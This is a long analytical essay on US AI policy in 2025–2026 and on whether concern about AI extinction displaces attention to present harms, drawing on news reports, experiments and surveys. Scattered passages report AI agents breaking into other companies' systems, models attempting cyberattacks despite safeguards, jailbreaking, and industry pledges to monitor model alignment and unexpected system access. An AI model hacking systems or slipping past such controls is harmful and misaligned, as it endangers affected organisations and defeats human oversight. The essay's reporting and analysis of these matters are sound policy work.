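Before taking office, Trump chose David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but the leading models were staying close together. That was a reasonable point against an intelligence explosion, though Carlsmith's argument does not depend on one.

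Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was just as dismissive of his predecessors when he renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In the same statement, he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure by national security standards. He rejected Biden's safety policy but kept the part that dealt with weapons and hacking.

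The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the same distinction. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. But it also called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Critics such as Emily Bender had complained that fantasies about AI were distracting NIST from real harms. Officials who shared her contempt for those fantasies then took charge, and they cut much of the work she wanted while keeping much of the work she had complained about.

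### Why Burns and Fall left

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was head of CAISI for a few days in April 2026, though he may never have fully taken up the post. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. It said the Commerce Department had picked Burns but settled on Chris Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

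According to a correction, Mitchell's article previously said that Burns would leave CAISI. The two accounts therefore differ mainly on whether he had already started. The Wall Street Journal's sources, like the Post, said he was days into the job. Either way, the appointment was reversed very late, and the department never publicly explained why.

Burns was reportedly removed because of his former employer, Anthropic, and no account mentions his beliefs about extinction. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Some officials thought this feud was behind Burns's removal. Paul Christiano was much better known for predicting doom but kept his government job, which suggests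 that the White House was not removing people for fearing AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described him as CAISI's head of AI safety that summer.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official saying his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The Commerce Department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced him as the next director and praised his scientific leadership. Neither Fall nor the department gave a reason for his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

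This turnover is hard to see as better governance. The claims that the Commerce Department rushed Christiano's appointment in 2024 and that the White House removed Burns because of his employer both rest on anonymous sources, though several news organisations reported the second and officials do not deny replacing him. Political interference in the institute's staffing can evidently happen without anyone believing that AI could cause extinction.

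### A small budget and little influence

Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million: its regular $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press's funding ratio of eight to one excludes the loan.

Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not mention. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it is not neutral on whether the institute deserves more money, but readers can check the companies' documents.

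Members of Congress from both parties wanted to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed. A more ambitious draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. OpenAI also asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

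Meanwhile the administration made the institute less visible. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would let government scientists test new models before release. Reuters found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources later said that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order.

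### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June, Trump signed that order, which set up the voluntary system for testing models before release. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of measuring models' cyber ability and deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to the Office of Senator Budd, the NSA's director would decide when to share the classified results with developers and researchers.

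The order was a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both wanted security to count for more in judging models, especially after Anthropic built Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks. Sacks, who had by then left his White House job but still advised Trump, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to Bessent's fear of what Mythos could do to the financial sector. So by the middle of 2026, the officials with the most influence over AI policy were worried about what AI could do to banks rather than about extinction.

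A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the new system in place. The report also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Anonymous sources told the Journal that officials including Cairncross had given the instruction and that CAISI was still testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order directed a new group to do what CAISI already did. In the statement the Journal quoted, a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together but did not address the halt.

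CAISI nevertheless published two more assessments of Chinese models. It completed its study of GLM-5.2 on 8 July (CAISI 2026) and released the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. CAISI warned that GLM-5.2 would help users develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. NIST also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during tests.

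The Journal may still have been right about the halt. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, since the administration had an interest in warning American companies about them. Or they may have lifted the ban for a few weeks. Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact terms are unknown. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November Associated Press wrote that the institute no longer published its research. That claim is too broad if "research" includes guidance, because the institute issued advice on incidents under its newest name. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the White House restricted public assessments in June but did not stop them all.

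There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank would help criminals, and the NSA has more experience than NIST in protecting such information. Secrecy about the testing rules is harder to defend. In November the administration refused to release key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came from Cairncross's office.

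### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. Citing national security, it told the company to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, as Straight Arrow News reports in *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline entirely.

The White House said it had first threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after it learned that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), personality clashes also contributed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had not tried hard enough to "appreciate the ideological differences". The talks that followed were about jailbreaking. Lutnick lifted the controls after almost three weeks and said the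 company had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV.

CAISI had little to do with the decision, though its job was to evaluate such models. It seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took them offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence, and attributed the outcome to a struggle between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the White House science office, the Treasury and the NSA among the participants in the technical discussions. One source thought this was far more agencies than a single technical problem required.

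Trump's officials took action that made two leading models unavailable to everyone, including Americans, and none of their stated reasons was a fear of extinction. Biden's order had not gone this far, since it required companies to report on their models but not to seek permission. People who dislike heavy-handed AI policy therefore cannot assume that it will end when the extinction forecast loses support.

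The officials did have one advantage under the evidence test, because testers can observe whether a model hacks computers or whether users can get round its safeguards, but nobody can observe an AI takeover in advance. The government may have had good grounds for the controls, but it did not publish the tests, and the institute best placed to explain them had just lost its freedom to do so.

### Loss of control under another name

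Trump and the technology executives signed the accord on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking by their own agents and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. The Associated Press reports that Trump's policy changes came after the resignation, but that order does not prove that the resignation caused them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, each company promised to set up internal controls to monitor what its AI can do, create a team to run them, work with independent outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the team. Trump called the accord morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

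Supporters liked the accord because it was quick. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative opinion article, argues that it is better than years of rulemaking by agencies that move far more slowly than the technology. A slow rule may well be obsolete before it takes effect. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. But the companies choose and pay their auditors under the accord, and in November the administration still had not said how it would check that they kept their promises.

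The Townhall article also shows how far the concern had spread beyond effective altruists. It describes the race to build AI that designs its own successors, with no human involved, as a danger that no American consumer asked for. Its author opposes new regulation but wants companies to promise at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary people, which would severely limit AI research.

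In September Trump also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI. Federal documents now use the new term for every technology that the law defines as AI, whereas Bostrom's book used it for a machine far beyond human ability, and possibly the last thing people would ever build. Military guidance on the order leaves existing rules on security, privacy and responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new term is therefore not evidence that the government had come to expect superintelligent machines.

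The Super Intelligence Force's work is better evidence that the concern had returned. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force. At their first meeting, in October, members agreed to address risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV. They commissioned a report on these subjects from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. They also planned a way for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but did not discuss any new laws.

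"Model control" could mean several things, including control over who may use a model, but the companies' later promises connect it more clearly to loss of control. On 3 December they met officials and agreed to announce, by the end of the year, a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models" and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The quoted words come from a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and they are close to what a safety researcher might have written in 2023. The companies also agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold the first meetings of their board committees by that same January date.

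The officials have not adopted the forecast that usually accompanies such language. Trump does not share the fear that AI will escape human control, and he says its development cannot be held back. Clayton calls the subject a "national security issue" and thinks pausing while other countries carry on would be a bad strategy. Sacks has moved further. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that he backed the warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and the idea of a slowdown. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, which is also an argument for leaving the decision to them. He now co-chairs the council that will write the report on model control, so a leading critic of the doomers will help decide how seriously the government takes part of their argument.

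### The institute moves closer to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. According to CNA's summary of the report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job.

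The Associated Press also reported in November that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Neither report establishes that the three officials moved, but together they are fairly good evidence that the institute was losing its independence.

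Some people told the Associated Press that this could be good for the institute, because officials close to Trump might get it more attention and money. Others feared that the White House would soften findings to please the technology industry. The export controls partly support both views. CAISI was too far from the decision-makers to influence the controls, and those decision-makers were lobbying for particular companies or quarrelling with them.

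Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, questioned what role would be left for the government's testers if the largest companies set up their own testing systems and hired outside evaluators. Companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. But companies also give CAISI access voluntarily, so it can offer a stronger check only if Congress gives it the power to require access.

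### Did present harms gain attention?

Federal agencies did less about discrimination by AI after January 2025, though they should have had more room for work on present harms if work on extinction had been crowding it out. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instructions on hiring, housing and benefits, and his administration used the Action Plan to tell NIST to remove diversity from its risk framework. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also worked with Sacks to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, which were among the few American rules written specifically for present harms from AI.

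Sexual images are the clearest exception. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is a real gain for victims, but the fall of extinction concern does not explain it, because the Senate had already passed a version in December 2024, when Biden was president. The law has not ended the problem, and Townhall still complained of an increase in "nudify" apps in November 2026.

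Consumer protection returned to the agenda in October 2026, at the same meeting as model control. Trump appointed Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to the Super Intelligence Force, which planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection with the Justice Department and other agencies. The Force also promised to consult civil liberties advocates. If the two subjects competed for attention, one would expect consumer protection to do better while officials were ignoring loss of control. One meeting is weak evidence, however, and the committee is still only planned.

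Amos Toh of the Brennan Center complains that national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He bases this partly on the choice of Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, for the force. He thinks officials should publicly explain decisions of such consequence. The facts about secrecy largely support him. They also suggest that critics of extinction concern may have misidentified what displaces civil-rights work, since an official who cares only about Chinese hackers can neglect biased hiring software as thoroughly as one worried about an AI takeover.

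Britain's AI institute dropped bias and disinformation from its remit in February 2025, under a government that had not campaigned against concern about extinction. The US and British governments both moved towards security and away from social harms, despite their different attitudes to extinction risk. That makes it less likely that either attitude was the main cause, though British ministers may also have wanted to please Washington.

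### Why the test is only rough

The main weakness of the test is that the critics who gained power wanted different things from those who had complained about present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Sacks all thought the extinction forecast was bad science, but Gebru and Bender wanted the government to look more closely at what companies do with AI, while Sacks wanted it to leave the companies alone. An administration that rejected the forecast and cared about civil rights would have been a much better test, but the United States has not had one since the extinction statement.

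The technology also changed. In 2023 officials were arguing about dangers that nobody had seen. By the summer of 2026, models could carry out serious cyberattacks, and agents had broken into other companies' systems. Officials might have returned to questions of control even if no one had written about extinction. But people worried about extinction had already developed tests and vocabulary that may have made the danger easier to recognise.

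Concern about extinction never completely left the government. Christiano stayed, CAISI kept testing, and Horizon kept placing fellows. The companies' leaders had access to Trump throughout. By June 2026, when Bessent and Cairncross prevailed, the people who scorned the concern had lost some of their influence over policy. The first 16 months or so of Trump's term therefore give the clearest evidence of what happens when critics run policy, but most of the dramatic events came later.

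Voters gave politicians another reason to act. Townhall cites a poll in which 63 percent of respondents believed that AI could destroy humanity. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin reported in December 2026 that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Wiblin hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that campaigns on AI risk. A president facing midterm elections could respond to such polls without believing that the voters were right.

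These two years therefore count against a strong version of the distortion charge, in which fear of extinction was the main thing keeping the US government from making sound policy or addressing present harms. They are much weaker evidence against a milder version, in which the fear took some staff time and money that a sympathetic administration would have spent on discrimination or fraud. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Wiblin's count. Overriding a veto would still take 290 and 67 votes, so for the next two years any binding rule on either kind of harm will probably need Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

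## Does attention to extinction crowd out attention to present harms?

Federal work on discrimination did not recover when people who dismissed the extinction forecast took over US policy. Concern about extinction could still use up some of the time, money and expertise that governments would otherwise spend on present harms, as critics have argued since the spring of 2023. In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They objected that the call did nothing about existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

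Others soon made similar complaints. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, wage theft through management software, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Deborah Raji said science-fiction stories about AI distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to an editorial in the journal Nature, quotes the editorial's advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

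Much of this worry is about scarce resources. A legislature passes few laws on AI in a year, a minister has time for only a few advisers, and a research funder has a fixed budget. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson pointed out that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson wanted governments to continue safety research but extend it beyond how the systems work to how people and institutions use them.

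Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in the magazine Noema that concern about one danger might displace concern about another, because attention is finite and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. This displacement could happen in public opinion, in what journalists and politicians discuss, or in what institutions fund and require, and a finding about one of these doesn't establish whether it happens in the others.

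Present harms can get a smaller share of attention without getting less attention. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year on AI, including 8 on present harms. Warnings of extinction then lead it to spend 20 hours, including 10 on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but the time has risen by two hours. Critics who cite the share and defenders who cite the hours would both be right, but attention to present harms is crowded out only if the hours fall.

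### Three experiments on public opinion

The best evidence is about what ordinary people think. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

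Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then gave up to three kinds of rating. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance that the problem would occur within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted P values correct for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

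| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risks, capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
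| Immediate risks, capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause an existential disaster, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Of the seven results for immediate risks, the only negative one came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so it deserves some attention.

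The fall in the rated impact of immediate harms did not recur in the third experiment. That experiment should count for more because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from the published coefficients and unadjusted P values suggests that its results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Weighting the two experiments equally would still give an average fall of only 0.16 points.

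The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which may not have the same effect as years of news. They could also give every danger the highest rating, so they didn't have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks in the first two experiments, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is good advice for discussion, though budgets often require a choice.

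### Which warnings move people?

Messages about extinction may be too weak to draw much public attention away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did worst because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced.

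Search data fit this explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm apparently did more to interest the public in regulation than the extinction warnings of 2023 did.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and advocacy groups that want stronger rules on AI, including rules against extinction risk. They tested which messages were persuasive but did not test whether one message reduced the effect of another. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is too preoccupied with extinction to care about anything else.

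### Why opinion cannot settle the matter

Voters' opinions may have little effect on how governments divide their resources. Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They note that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues to which the public gives low priority. A few advisers could then redirect an agency without changing anyone's mind outside it. If an official moves three of an agency's ten bias researchers to work on loss of control, work on bias loses 30 percent of its staff, even if every voter still thinks bias is the more urgent problem.

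A government can also neglect a problem that voters care about for reasons unrelated to headlines about extinction. The UK institute dropped bias and disinformation from its work despite public concern about immediate harms.

Surveys of people who work on policy are therefore more relevant than surveys of the public. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European experts over two rounds in 2024. When asked about dangers to democratic societies, 55 percent of respondents were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46 percent about disinformation and 41 percent about algorithmic discrimination. Several wrote that they worried more about such near-term and medium-term problems than about existential risk. These experts were evidently paying attention to present harms a year after the extinction statement. But only 22 people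 took part in the first round, from 203 invitations, and nobody had asked the same people before the statement.

### What got onto the agenda?

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms had lost attention after extinction entered the news that spring. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms. He compared Google searches before and after the burst of news. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.5 standard deviations, for AI ethics by 1.0 and for copyright by 1.3, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Prominent critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

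The rise in searches proves little, because people were becoming more curious about AI in general. Grunewald therefore built a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction news from that general interest. In the model, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.2, though that could be due to chance.

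These estimates slightly support the critics on two subjects, but the model assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. Grunewald admits this is unrealistic and calls the evidence weak. The model also implies that interest in existential risk reduced searches for Paul Christiano, which makes little sense.

Official meetings are better evidence of whom politicians listened to. By Grunewald's count, three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. He considers this some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national policy were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable only if someone does deal with those problems elsewhere.

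The US Senate consulted more widely in its AI Insight Forums of late 2023. Ryan-Mosely, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, wrote that early coverage of the first forum emphasised Elon Musk's talk of "civilizational risks", although Raji also attended. The eighth forum, in December, concerned "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the speakers, but also a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which lobbied against strict AI rules.

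Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, spoke at the same forum. She told senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to deal with the ways AI was already harming Americans (Data & Society, 2023). So even the forum on doomsday risks included a critic of the focus on them. Being included doesn't guarantee influence, though, and coverage of the first forum suggests that the press was more interested in Musk.

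Some critics think the vocabulary of AI safety is itself harmful. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that governments must consider "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023) still objected, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, that her speech anchored policy to the idea of safe AI. The worry makes sense because a government can mention discrimination constantly and still treat it as a fault for engineers to fix, when the victims want a right they can enforce in court. Search data and lists of speakers would not reveal this problem.

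Politicians have also made the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out.

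### The "visibility gap"

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues made the most developed academic case that governance had neglected present harms. They describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and the speculative risks that dominated initiatives such as the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. To show what governments were missing, they reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT. They sorted these harms and risks into 14 categories and grouped the effects by whether they fell on individuals, society or the natural world.

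The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues shows that researchers had documented or discussed a wide range of harms, with a substantial number of papers on bias and discrimination. However, they counted only research papers, not how often governments discussed each kind of risk, so their claim about governance rests on their reading of a few prominent initiatives. Including Biden's executive order, which has sections on work, housing and civil rights, would have made the gap between research and government attention look smaller.

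The review also cannot show whether academic research suffered. The database search stopped in July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, and papers take longer than that to write. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also acknowledge that they covered only English-language academic work, much of it not peer-reviewed.

### Money for research

The available figures on research money come mostly from individual grants. Grunewald looked at funders of groups working on present harms and found no sudden loss of funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American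 philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, without setting a timetable.

These funders already cared about present harms, and some had probably begun planning their 2023 grants before extinction became news. Their grants show that concern about extinction did not immediately end philanthropic support for its critics. We can't use them to judge whether it affected government grants or led able young researchers to choose one field over the other. That would require spending and hiring records by topic, from the same funders and universities, for several years before and after 2023.

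Even a large rise in spending on extinction risk would not prove that work on present harms had lost money. Open Philanthropy gave heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk because its donors cared about it. If they had not, they would more likely have funded another cause they favoured than civil-rights lawyers. Public spending is a better place to look for displacement, because ministers choose among many groups' demands. But Sunak's £100 million took money from work on present harms only if he would otherwise have spent some of it there.

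Lazar and Nelson correctly noted that companies cut their trust and safety teams while spending more on another kind of safety. But technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, and they could have cut these teams to save money whether or not anyone inside worried about extinction.

### Laws against present harms

Legislators continued to pass laws against present harms after 2023, which suggests that extinction had not taken over their agendas. In 2024 Illinois barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. In 2025 Congress passed a law on nonconsensual intimate images, and California and New York required the makers of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

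Newsom also vetoed SB 1047, which targeted catastrophic harm from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues note that one of his reasons was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. In that case politicians gave the bill a great deal of attention, but the bills that became law dealt with harms people could already see.

New York offers the critics a better example. *Testimony* (2026), written evidence for a senate hearing on AI risk, complains that recent legislation there covers only systems with computing costs above $100 million, and only disasters that kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion in damage. It accepts that governments must regulate such disasters but argues that this definition of high risk leaves out harms already happening. A cheap program that wrongly rejects thousands of tenants would not meet the threshold. Still, another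 law can cover a harm that this one leaves out, as New York's rules on chatbots show.

The number and variety of these laws make it hard to argue that attention to extinction crowded out much legislation on present harms. They can't prove that it crowded out none, since legislators might have passed more if they had heard less about extinction. Present harms also have political advantages. A teenager's parents can testify about a chatbot, and a candidate who has been the victim of a deepfake doesn't need an expert to explain the danger.

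### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public debate on policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.

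The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.

The evidence on laws is most relevant to the fourth effect and counts against it. For the third, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024. Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline for more testing. Companies do respond to present harms when their reputations are at stake, but we can't infer from one public embarrassment what their lobbyists discuss in private.

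On executives' influence, Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, philanthropists and others signed the extinction statement alongside the executives, and that executives had influence in many industries long before anyone talked about AI takeover. They also find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in investment. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contends that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up AI development. But they may have done so by building AI systems rather than by warning about them.

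Hoes and Gilardi's experiments test none of these four effects, which concern investors, executives, companies and politicians. They address only one idea in the second premise, that a person who worries more about one danger must worry less about another. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention always works this way, but concede that the two concerns may sometimes compete. For example, someone worried about present harms might want a developer to remove biased and abusive text from its training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think this does nothing about the main danger.

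The reconstruction also leaves out expert seats, staff and research grants, which are central to Lazar and Nelson's case. A critic could stop claiming any of the four effects and still argue that universities hired the wrong people or that an agency used its few engineers on the wrong tests. Refuting the reconstruction therefore does not refute every claim of distraction.

Narayanan, however, has abandoned the argument. In May 2023 he co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which held that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He rejected the claim about policy as well as the one about opinion, arguing that safety and ethics campaigners had benefited from each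 other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His view deserves some weight because he remains a leading critic of extinction forecasts and had publicly taken the other side.

### Rules that serve both concerns

If campaigners on both sides want the same rules, attention to one danger can help address the other. Haven asked Congress for enforceable rules on accountability, transparency, civil rights and data protection, and for a right to choose not to use AI. Gebru and her co-authors wanted developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also agreed with parts of the letter they were criticising, including its proposal to watermark synthetic media.

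*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap between the groups' aims, despite past conflict over priorities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, goes further, arguing that bias, misinformation and privacy belong within AI safety. It says people should drop the arbitrary division between the two fields and judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

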